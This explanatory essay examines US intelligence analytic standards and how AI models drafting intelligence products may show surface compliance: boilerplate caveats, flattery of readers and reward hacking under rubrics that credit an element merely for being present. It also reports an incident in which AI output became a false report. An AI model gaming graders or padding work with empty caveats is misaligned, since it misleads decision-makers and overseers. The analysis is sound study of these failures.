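# Surface Compliance with Intelligence Analytic Standards by AI Analysts: Boilerplate Caveats and Imitated Tradecraft

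## What do intelligence analytic standards ask for, and where does AI come in?

Intelligence analysts read what a government's spy agencies collect and write assessments of it, called analytic products, for decision-makers. In the United States, written rules require analysts to describe their sources, state how uncertain they are and consider explanations other than their own. The agencies have begun to use large language models to help write these products. A model trained on many documents that follow the rules can reproduce the required wording, but it may do so without the reasoning that the wording should report. The result would be surface compliance, in which the caveat or alternative view is on the page but would read the same whatever the evidence.

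### Where the standards came from

The American rules respond to two intelligence failures. US intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they held pieces of relevant information. In October 2002 they issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Congress then passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The law required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of politics, drawn from all available sources and sound in its tradecraft, meaning the analysts' methods of work.

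J.M. McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, issued the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) on 21 June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. The present text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which James Clapper, a later director, signed on 2 January 2015. The agencies' web page, *IC Analytic Standards*, gives June 2023 as the date of the latest revision. The technical amendments since 2015 deal with annual training and the analytic ombuds, an official to whom analysts can bring complaints of bias or political pressure, and do not change what a product must contain.

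ICD 203 has five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must apply nine tradecraft standards, which make up the fifth. Under those nine, a product should:

1. describe how good and how credible its sources, data and methods are;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgements;
3. keep the underlying information apart from the analysts' assumptions and judgements;
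4. assess alternatives;
5. be relevant to its reader and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed or stayed the same;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visuals where they help.

The first, second and fourth standards matter most here, because each calls for a recognisable kind of sentence or paragraph that a writer could supply by habit. Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a country will test a long-range missile within a month. She has a four-day-old satellite image of fuel trucks at the launch site, and a report from one human source who heard about a planned test from a colleague.

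### Describing sources

For each source that matters, the analyst should state what makes it more or less credible. ODNI's factors include the source's access to the information, the age of the information, the source's motives and possible bias, and the chance that an adversary is feeding it false material. A companion ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how to present this. The current version, which replaced one from October 2007, provides for four devices.

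Analysts must add a source reference citation, which is a numbered endnote, each time the text cites a source directly or a particular judgement, alternative or confidence level depends on one. A source descriptor briefly describes the quality of a single source and must bear on specific judgements in the product. In the missile case, it would record that the human source had only second-hand access, because the forecast relies on that source's report. A source summary statement, which ODNI strongly encourages but does not require, covers the whole body of sources: its strengths and weaknesses, which sources the main judgements depend on, and where the sources corroborate or contradict each other. An appended reference citation is optional and points to background material.

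ODNI says these requirements are meant to let readers make an informed assessment of the sources, so a descriptor has to give the reader information specific to its source. "Reporting on this subject is of varying reliability" would fit the missile assessment and nearly any other, and would not help the reader weigh the second-hand report.

### Likelihood and confidence

The second tradecraft standard separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable the analyst judges an event to be. Confidence is how well founded she thinks that judgement is, given the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and her understanding of the topic.

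For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

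The scale excludes 0 and 100%, so it has no term for an impossible or a certain event. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms, and a product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same assessment of probability.

Confidence levels ("high confidence", "low confidence") have no percentages attached. In the missile case, the analyst might put the chance of a test at about 70%, or "likely", but with low confidence, because her estimate rests on one indirect source and on trucks that could be there for maintenance. Conversely, she can have high confidence in "roughly even chance" if, according to good records, the country has tested a missile in about half of all months for twenty years.

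When a product uses a confidence level, the analyst must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. ODNI's stated reason is "to avoid confusion". For example, a hurried reader may take "we have low confidence that a test is likely" to mean that a test is unlikely, or may think "high confidence" contradicts "roughly even chance", though it doesn't. So the analyst writes two sentences: "A test within the month is likely. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on a single source with indirect access."

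Under the standard, products should also note what causes the uncertainty (old information, too little of it, gaps, the nature of the question) and explain how it affects the analysis. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. A product that contains only "likely" and "low confidence" uses the standard's vocabulary but omits most of what it calls for.

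It is unclear how closely human analysts follow the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls having written and edited thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework, and says colleagues wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without thinking much about the bands. The writer proposes replacing the seven categories with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That overstates the precision the scale requires, since "likely" covers 25 points and only the two outermost bands are that narrow. The account of how analysts used the scale is one person's recollection, with no count to support it, but if it is roughly right, past assessments are a poor guide to what the terms mean, for a new analyst or for a model.

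### Alternatives

Analysis of alternatives is the systematic assessment of hypotheses other than the main judgement, whether rival explanations of past events or other ways that events could go. ODNI asks analysts to identify plausible alternatives and assess them by addressing factors such as their assumptions, likelihood or implications for US interests. Products should also give indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. This analysis matters most when the main judgement is very uncertain, the question is complex, or an improbable event would have large consequences.

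The missile analyst has at least two alternatives to consider: the trucks may be part of routine maintenance, or the government may be staging preparations for satellites to see, with no plan to launch. Maintenance crews would probably remove the fuel within days, whereas a government staging preparations might issue public warnings and then let the date pass. If the alternatives paragraph described these signs, the reader would know what to watch for. Merely noting that "other explanations remain possible" would satisfy only a reader checking that the paragraph was included.

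### Boilerplate, and wording that is uniform on purpose

ODNI's directive itself includes some protection against compliance in form only. Under the seventh tradecraft standard, analysts explaining a changed or unchanged judgement should avoid boilerplate, which is wording that recurs from product to product whatever the evidence, and make clear how new information or different reasoning led to the judgement. A recurrent product such as a daily crisis report need not confirm that its judgements are the same as yesterday's, which removes one occasion for a stock sentence. Under the eighth standard, on accuracy, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong." A product that hedges every claim until no outcome could contradict it therefore breaks this standard, however much uncertainty it expresses. Similarly, ICD 206 bars analysts from adding appended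 citations solely to show how much research they did.

These protections are narrower than they may look. ICD 203 uses the word "boilerplate" only once, in the passage on changed judgements. It gives no similar warning in its requirements on sources, uncertainty or alternatives, though having to give causes and indicators there also discourages stock phrases.

Other parts of the directives deliberately make wording uniform, most clearly in the likelihood terms. A reader can rely on "likely" only if every analyst uses it for the same range. Endnotes have fixed elements in every product. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must derive the source descriptor from the original report, and if they change it substantially, they must indicate the change and give a reason. Two products that cite the same report should therefore describe it in much the same words. Repetition alone is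 thus weak evidence of a fault. A hundred products may all use "likely" correctly, provided the evidence in each case pointed to a probability between 55 and 80%.

Analysts could comply with the standards superficially well before AI models were available to help them. ICD 203 makes its standards the core criteria for reviewing products, and ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the agencies, in addition to the agencies' internal reviews. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", but reports no measurement of how far that has happened. People also disagree about whether particular products meet the standards. In February 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or revision of 19 reports, which the agency presented as a way to remove bias. According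 to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, several former officials who read the three reports the CIA posted in redacted form questioned the basis for the decision.

### How a language model becomes an analyst's tool

A language model goes through several stages before an analyst can use it, and each can affect how it handles the wording described above.

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next word fragment in a very large body of text. That text may include declassified estimates and published threat assessments, along with much journalism and commentary that borrows their phrasing. The pretrained model can continue a document in the style in which it began.

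Fine-tuning on examples turns a model with that ability into an assistant. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the parameters until the model's answers resemble them. An agency could use its own finished products as examples. Developers then train the model on ratings. People or another model score or compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that scored well. The raters may work from a rubric, a list of criteria, and ICD 203 would be an obvious choice.

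Written instructions come last and do not change the model's parameters. Whoever runs the tool puts text before the analyst's request, and that text might include the likelihood table and an instruction to include alternatives. The source reports are usually added at the same point.

Nothing in this sequence guarantees that anyone checks whether "low confidence" fits the reports the model was working from. This is the main reason to suspect that training may teach only the form.

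### What the agencies have done so far

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described the agency's use of AI at a Special Competitive Studies Project event on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The CIA would also put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. Ellis said these would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

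It is uncertain how much of the work on that first report AI did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, while Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's stronger description needs better evidence. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that humans would stay in the process when the agency uses its planned AI coworkers. According to Semafor, Ellis expected these coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

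Ellis's list of tasks includes helping to write the key judgements and comparing the draft with the standards. If models do both, the same kind of system helps write the text and gives a first opinion on whether it complies.

Since April, the agencies have been under pressure to move faster. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed them to buy and deploy AI more quickly (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*), and the CIA has since reorganised its technology offices. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech", Ratcliffe said (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). There is some unease about this within the profession. In *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence,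 argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error.

In September 2026 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that an analyst at a US special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays CNN's report, the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, before officials realised that the threat was not real, according to The New Republic's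 *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

Both articles retell CNN's account, so neither independently confirms it, and neither the command nor the Pentagon had issued a statement when Hindustan Times wrote. If the account is right, the second use of AI is the one that bears on analytic standards, because it put a false finding into the format readers expect from finished work. CNN quoted experts who said the government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. ODNI does have a rule on documenting the use of an AI tool, in a supplement to ICD 206 that Pangea Research says covers open-source work.

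## What is the difference between meeting a standard and only looking as if one had?

An element of an analytic product, such as a source caveat or a paragraph on alternatives, is surface-only if the writer would have written the same thing had the evidence or reasoning it reports been different. A product shows surface compliance when it contains the elements that the standards call for but at least one of them is surface-only. The wording alone cannot show whether an element is surface-only, because that depends on what the writer would have written in another case. For example, "Some of our information is dated" may come from an analyst who checked the dates or from one who puts the sentence in every product.

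An element "reads the same" if its meaning is unchanged, so swapping "dated" for "not recent" makes no difference. The change in the evidence also has to matter, so a caveat about a 21-day-old image can stay as it is for a 22-day-old one. And the change has to bear on what the element reports. A caveat about an image's age need not change when a human source turns out to be lying. Language models usually produce somewhat different text each time they get the same request, so an element written by a model is surface-only if its meaning varies no more between two sets of evidence than between repeated runs on one set.

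The definition requires dependence but not understanding. If software reads the date in an image file and prints "this image is 21 days old", its caveat passes even though the software understands nothing, because the caveat's purpose is to give the reader the right date. The software would fail at the next step, explaining whether the date matters. Three weeks matters a great deal for an image of trucks, which can leave overnight, but hardly at all for an image of a bridge.

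### One question, two assessments

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether an army will seize a border town within 60 days. A satellite image from three weeks ago shows 40 fuel trucks at a depot near the town. On Monday a human source reported that the army has orders to take the town, but he heard this from a cousin and has a record of exaggerating. On Tuesday the analyst's agency intercepted a call in which an officer asked for bridging equipment by the end of the month. The army would need that equipment to cross the river into the town, but also uses it in a nearby exercise every autumn.

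She could write this:

> The army is unlikely to seize the town within 60 days. We have low confidence in this judgement because reporting is limited and of varying reliability. Some of our information may be dated, and some sources may have their own motives. Other explanations remain possible, and the situation could change quickly. We will continue to monitor developments.

A reviewer with a checklist would find a likelihood term from the official scale, a confidence level in its own sentence, a reason for the low confidence, and a line each on sources and alternatives. But everything after the opening sentence could appear unchanged in an assessment of a coup or a missile test.

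She could also write this:

> 1. The army is unlikely to seize the town within 60 days. We think it is preparing for its autumn exercise.
> 2. Our confidence in this judgement is low. Our only image of the depot is three weeks old, our human source is weak, and the intercept fits an exercise as well as an attack.
> 3. The image shows 40 fuel trucks near the town. We do not know whether they are still there.
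> 4. A human source reported on Monday that the army has orders to take the town. He heard this from a cousin and has exaggerated before.
> 5. On Tuesday an officer asked for bridging equipment by the end of the month. The army would need it to reach the town but also uses it in the exercise.
> 6. The main alternative is that the army is using the exercise as cover for an attack. Ammunition or field hospitals arriving at the depot would make this more likely.
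> 7. A new image of the depot would do most to reduce our uncertainty.

The two assessments reach the same judgement with the same confidence. Now suppose the satellite took the image yesterday and everything else stays the same.

| Point in the longer assessment | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| 1. Likelihood | The analyst should reconsider it; the term may or may not change |
| 2. Confidence | The level may stay low, but the age of the image can no longer be a reason |
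| 3. Image | The doubt about whether the trucks are still there should go |
| 4. Human source | No change |
| 5. Intercept | No change |
| 6. Alternative | It stays, with more weight if the likelihood in point 1 has gone up |
| 7. What would help | The request for a new image should go; evidence on ammunition would now help more |

Points 4 and 5 matter as much as the others. A writer who softened or strengthened the sentence about the human source because an image was more recent would be basing the wording on a general impression rather than on the source.

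Whether the likelihood term should change depends on how much the newer date changes the probability of an attack. Suppose the analyst began at 30%, or odds of 30 to 70. If trucks at the depot yesterday raise the odds by half, to 45 to 70, the probability becomes about 39% and "unlikely" still applies. If they double the odds, to 60 to 70, it becomes about 46%, which is "roughly even chance" on the scale. A reasonable analyst could defend either. An unchanged sentence about the image is therefore strong evidence that the writer ignored the new date, but an unchanged likelihood term is weak evidence because each term covers a wide range of probabilities.

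The short assessment would still look compliant if the evidence changed and the wording stayed the same. "Some of our information may be dated" happened to be apt when the image was three weeks old. If the evidence were an image from yesterday and two reports from this week, the same sentence would raise a doubt that the evidence does not support.

Changing one fact in this way while holding the rest fixed is an evidence-swap test, and it also exposes the other stock phrases. "The situation could change quickly" is a reflexive hedge, because it would still fit if three good sources had placed troops in the town's suburbs. "Other explanations remain possible" names no hypothesis, so no evidence could count for or against it. An alternatives section can name a hypothesis and still be formulaic. If the army had cancelled this year's exercise, a writer who always offers "this may be an exercise"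 would still offer it, and the paragraph would look specific to a reader who had not heard about the cancellation. The remark about sources and their motives is generic because it would fit any source and gives no hint that this one exaggerates.

### Hard cases

A weekly report on a closed country might include the sentence "We have no source inside the general staff" in every issue for a year because it has been true all year. The sentence is not surface-only, however often it recurs, if the analysts would delete it in the week the agency recruited such a source. But while the facts stay the same, an outsider cannot tell it from a sentence that everybody has stopped reading. To find out, someone has to wait for the facts to change or give the writer an altered file.

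The likelihood terms are prescribed, but an analyst's choice among the seven can still depend on the evidence. Some other prescribed text, such as the disclaimer in a product that mixes the two official sets of terms, describes a convention rather than evidence, so the definition does not apply to it.

A correct judgement surrounded by empty caveats is a harder case, and the short border-town assessment may well be one. Perhaps the analyst weighed all three reports properly, arrived at "unlikely", and then filled in the rest from habit. Her judgement would then depend on the evidence but her caveats would not, which is why the definition applies to single elements and not to whole products. Her readers still could not tell that the human source's report deserved little weight, or that a new image was worth requesting.

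A correct judgement may still not have depended on the evidence. Few border towns change hands in any given 60 days, so a writer who answered "unlikely" for all of them would nearly always be right, but would give no warning about the town that fell. Even the main judgement can therefore meet a standard only in appearance. The objectivity standard in ODNI's directive comes close to addressing this problem, since it holds that earlier judgements should not unduly constrain analysis when new developments call for a change.

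The opposite case is the hardest for the definition. Suppose the analyst writes, accurately, that the human source exaggerates and got the report second-hand, then judges an attack "very likely", mainly on his word. Her caveat depends on the evidence, since she would have written something else about a reliable eyewitness. But a caveat in a finished assessment also implies that the writer took the weakness into account, and she didn't. Since the definition covers both the evidence and the reasoning, the caveat is surface-only as a report of her reasoning. Her product would meet half of ODNI's second tradecraft standard, because it names a cause of uncertainty without carrying it into the analysis. To check the other half, a reviewer has to make a different change, replacing the source with a reliable one, and see whether the judgement changes as well as the caveat.

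### Error, deception and flattery

An analyst who misreads the date and writes that the image is three days old has made an error, but she based her sentence on the file and would have written a different one if she had read a different date. Boilerplate is often true, since a caveat like "Reporting is limited" applies to nearly every question brought to an intelligence agency. So fact-checking would catch her error but not the boilerplate.

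Deliberate deception requires a writer who knows better and wants the reader to believe something false. A deceiver's text usually changes with the evidence, in the direction that misleads. For example, an analyst who wants a minister to trust her images will leave out the date when an image is old and include it when the image is fresh. Surface compliance can mislead a reader just as badly without anyone intending it. The two overlap when a writer who never considered an alternative adds a paragraph about one so that her reviewer will think she did. Intentions are much harder to establish in a model than in a colleague, and finding that a model's caveats do not vary with the evidence is not evidence that it set out to deceive anyone.

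Flattery makes the judgement depend on the reader. If the minister has just signed a trade deal with the neighbouring country, he would like to hear that the town is safe, and a flattering writer will shade "unlikely" into "very unlikely". ODNI's standard on political independence forbids analysts from shaping assessments to favour a particular audience, agenda or policy. To detect flattery, a reviewer has to use a preference-swap test, changing what the minister wants while keeping the evidence fixed. Changing the date of the image would not reveal it. Boilerplate caveats, by contrast, tend to be the same for every reader. A product can have both faults, and the stock caveats can then make a flattering judgement look careful.

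### Ceremony

Social scientists described organisations that look impressive but have little substance long before anyone worried about language models. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) separated an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) from its day-to-day work. They argued that many organisations adopt structures because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it makes the organisation more efficient. For example, some firms hire economists whose analyses nobody may read or believe. The analyses reassure investors, and after a failure they let managers show that they followed prudent procedures.

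General rules often fit particular work badly. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations cope by decoupling, which means letting the actual work differ from the formal structure, and by keeping inspection light or ceremonial. They expect this most where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, as with a school's graduates, who are harder to discredit than a car that a customer can inspect. Intelligence forecasts also seem hard to appraise. An analyst who gave an army a 30% chance of taking a town may have been right even if the army takes it, since events with that probability happen three times in ten. Readers who cannot easily judge a forecast will judge its form instead, which is a good reason to expect surface compliance in intelligence analysis, whether a person or an AI writes it.

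Meyer and Rowan's account of what lies behind the form fits a model badly. In their organisations, committed staff keep things running behind the ceremonial front by solving problems informally, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting good faith "in no way fraudulent". A model's caveat has no such staff behind it, and the model may have weighed the evidence in reaching its judgement and failed to convey this, or may not have weighed it at all. Decoupling also solves a conflict that the model does not face. Schools and hospitals keep their rules apart from their work because strict obedience would get in the way of the work, whereas a model can write a specific caveat in about as many words as a generic one without breaking any rule.

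The theory is a better fit for the agency that deploys the model. The CIA plans to have AI tools compare drafts with tradecraft standards. An agency could point to such a check as proof of diligence whether or not the check caught anything, much as the firms pointed to their economists.

### Verification

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) argued that people had come to expect more of audits than audits can deliver. He questioned how audits produce the assurance they offer. He also argued that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful, unintended effects.

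ODNI audits agencies' work against American analytic standards. It distributes rating criteria to the agencies, reports its findings to Congress and identifies exemplary products for use in training. The criteria therefore influence what analysts learn to write as well as how evaluators score it. If the criteria mostly record whether an element is present, analysts will learn to include it.

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) held that accounting and auditing do not inherently destroy value and may add to it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) presented his model of the audit trail as an answer to critics of the original thesis. An audit could help in the border town case, because an analyst who has to write a source descriptor may check who told the source about the orders and so discover the cousin.

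Human analysts know that evaluators will read their work, so they can adapt in advance and teach each other what scores well. Audits influence a model only when developers train it further on the scores or an agency puts the rating criteria into its instructions. An audit's influence is therefore easier to trace in a model than among people, at least for whoever holds the training records.

### Mimicry

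The closest parallel to surface compliance comes from research on development aid. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked why so many governments receive help for decades and gain so little ability to carry out their own policies. At their average pace since independence, the fifteen weakest states in the study would need about 672 years to reach Singapore's level. Part of the explanation is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere to hide that it does not work. An organisation can earn legitimacy by accomplishing things or by resembling those that do, and mimicry succeeds when the people who hand out money and approval accept the resemblance.

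Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) develop the idea in *Building State Capability*, where they compare the mimics to the scarlet kingsnake, a harmless snake with the coloured bands of the venomous coral snake. In one of their examples, Uganda's anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100, but raters also found that the country had the largest gap between law and practice. The researchers blame reviewers who look at money and procedures rather than results. They also describe how people define a problem as the lack of a favoured solution, then count adopting that solution as solving the problem. This applies almost unchanged to analytic standards. If a reviewer finds that a product "lacks an analysis of alternatives", adding a paragraph headed "Alternatives" answers the finding, whatever the paragraph contains.

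Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying is sometimes appropriate, because some problems have one technical answer that everyone should adopt, such as a cheap and effective vaccine. The fixed likelihood terms should be copied for the same reason, but caveats should not be, because each has to fit its own evidence.

In one way, the kingsnake is a better comparison for a model than the government ministry, because it deceives without intending to. It has bands because ancestors with such bands survived more often, and training can similarly favour careful-sounding text without the model intending anything. But a kingsnake keeps the same bands whatever is hunting it, while a model can write a caveat that follows the evidence in one sentence and a stock phrase in the next.

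The comparison with weak states fails because a model may already be able to meet the standard. A ministry that only copies the form of a working one cannot do the work, and on the researchers' figures it may not be able to for centuries. A model that wrote "some of our information may be dated" might have written "the image is three weeks old, and the trucks may have left" if its user had asked how the age of the image affected the judgement. If so, the model lacked only a reason to write the specific sentence unprompted, and that depends on what its training rewarded.

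## Why would training teach a model the wording without the reasoning?

Surface compliance can start at any stage, from a model's pretraining to the instructions in its prompt. The relevant experiments used medical and science questions, general chat, trivia and simulated navigation, not intelligence products, so applying their results to an analyst's tool requires inference.

### Imitation when the evidence is out of view

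The finished assessment of the border town might say "some of our information is dated", but it would not include the satellite image the analyst had on her screen. Training on finished products exposes a model to her caveat but seldom to the reporting that led her to write it.

A simplified case shows what the model then learns. Suppose half of an agency's products rest on thin reporting and half on strong reporting. Analysts hedge the main judgement in 80% of the thin cases and 20% of the strong ones, and nothing else in the text gives away which kind of case it is. During pretraining the model assigns a probability *q* to a hedge coming next, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the analyst wrote. If analysts hedge a share *p* of the time, the average penalty in bits is

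L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q)

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The model cannot tell thin cases from strong ones, so it can only learn the average *p*, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. After perfect training, it hedges half the time in both.

The analysts' hedges are useful to a reader. Before reading, she puts the chance that the reporting is thin at 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. If she sees a hedge, she raises her estimate to 80%, and if she doesn't, she lowers it to 20%. Either way, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the analysts' hedging gives her about 0.28 bits of information. The model hedges exactly as often as the analysts do, but its hedges give her no information, so her estimate stays at 50%.

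| Writer | Hedges when reporting is thin | Hedges when reporting is strong | Information about the reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with the reporting | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Model with no clue | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Model with a clue that is right three times in four | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.02 bits |
| Model that saw the reporting in training and sees it in use | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |

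The third row is closer to real documents, which usually contain some clues, such as the date of a source in an endnote. A clue that is right 75% of the time recovers only about 6% of the information.

An operator can make things worse by setting the tool to always choose the most probable wording. If 60% of the agency's products rested on thin reporting, the average rate of hedging would be 56%. A model that couldn't tell which products those were would assign a hedge a 56% probability in every case, so the tool would hedge all of its products.

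In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved that when a software agent learns by copying a teacher that has information the agent lacks, it learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it. In one of their examples, a goal lies at the left or right end of a corridor. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. An agent that sees only the nearest squares learns to step left or right with equal probability until it happens to get near one end.

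A student looking for a goal it cannot see should pick a direction, walk to the end and turn round if the goal is not there. It cannot learn this by copying a teacher who can see the goal, because that teacher never has to search. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) also attributes poor imitation to exploration that the expert never demonstrates. Finished intelligence products have the same gap, because an analyst who has read the file has no reason to write "I have not seen the reporting behind this sentence". They therefore contain few examples of the sentence a model would most often need.

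*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as the dominant way of understanding language model training. In *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao argued that if the human writer knew something the model cannot see, imitating the writer amounts to guessing the missing fact and continuing as confidently as if the model had observed it.

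Gao's version is more worrying than the hedging example, because the model can invent the details too. It might write "our source has only second-hand access" about a source it knows nothing about, because analysts often write such sentences. The caveat would look like a good source descriptor, but it would be surface-only and possibly false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such inventions. It shows that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appeared only once in its training text. A source's access and record are mostly facts of this kind.

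Showing the model the raw reporting changes the result, but the timing matters. If developers train the model on files of reports, each paired with the product an analyst wrote from it, the model can learn the 80% and 20% rates. Its hedges can then be as informative as the analysts', although it will also copy their lapses and leave a fifth of the thin cases unhedged.

The outcome is less certain if the model trained only on finished products and the agency later adds the reports to its prompt. The model then has the evidence, but the products it trained on didn't show how their caveats follow from reports, so it has to rely on what it learned about this from other documents.

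Even a complete file may leave out some of what the analyst knew. She may remember that a source was wrong last year, or have talked to the officer who collected the report. Gao points out that the model gives no sign that anything is missing. Weihs and colleagues found that, in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, students did better with teachers whose view was closer to their own. By analogy, the best training examples for an agency would be assessments by analysts who worked only from the file that the model will get.

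### Fine-tuning that changes style first

In 2023 several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning smaller open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did this with models of up to 13 billion parameters in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The method seemed to work at first because crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

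The imitators learned to copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original open model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. The smallest amount of training data in that comparison raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 99%. But on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

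An agency that fine-tunes a model on its finished products should expect the model to learn the house style early as well. A few thousand examples might be enough for it to write "we assess" and "low confidence" in the right places, and its drafts would look much better to anyone who judged them by style.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied which words fine-tuning changes. They took answers from a fine-tuned model and checked how the original pretrained model ranked each word fragment by probability at the same position. Across 1,000 examples, the two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of fragments ranked below the original model's top three choices. Many of these were openings, connecting words and safety disclaimers, such as "However", "Remember" and "cannot".

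Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models get nearly all their knowledge from pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them how an assistant talks. The finding is suggestive for caveats because hedges and disclaimers are among the words that shift most. But a small share of words can still matter a great deal. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" can reverse the judgment of an assessment several hundred words long.

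In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning is a matter of style. They adjusted only the last layer of a pretrained Llama 2 model, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of the next word fragment, to imitate the fine-tuned version. The adjusted model matched the fine-tuned one on safety and toxicity tests. On average, it also gained 78% of the improvement on a test of truthfulness and 58% on school mathematics. So most of what fine-tuning added was superficial in their sense, meaning that changing the last layer alone could reproduce it, but a good part of the gain in mathematics was not.

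In one of their examples, a customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The original model added the three prices and ignored the quantities, giving $203. The model with the adjusted last layer set out the cost of each item correctly and wrote "Therefore", but then wrongly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The fully fine-tuned model laid out its answer in much the same way and reached the right total, $694.

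The adjusted model's answer looked careful but was wrong, and the worry is that analytic products could have the same problem. Its new layout also helped, though, because a model that lists each item has to deal with the quantities. An "Alternatives" heading could similarly lead a model to consider a hypothesis it would otherwise have skipped.

These figures come from models released in 2023 and may not hold for current ones. Researchers also have not settled on a definition of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) is an attempt to make it measurable.

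### Scores that credit the element for being there

Training a model on scores is called reinforcement learning, and when no answer key exists, the scores may come from a rubric. In the common form set out in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model grader marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria satisfied:

R = (sum of the weights of satisfied criteria) ÷ (sum of all weights)

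If a rubric based on ICD 203 only checks that a likelihood term, a confidence level, a source caveat and an alternative are present, the stock and the specific border-town assessments both get the maximum reward. Training then doesn't favour the specific one. It may even favour the stock one, because a specific caveat is harder to write and may contain a mistake that loses a mark, while "some sources may have their own motives" works for every request.

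Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. One model grader supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models that were not used in training checked the results.

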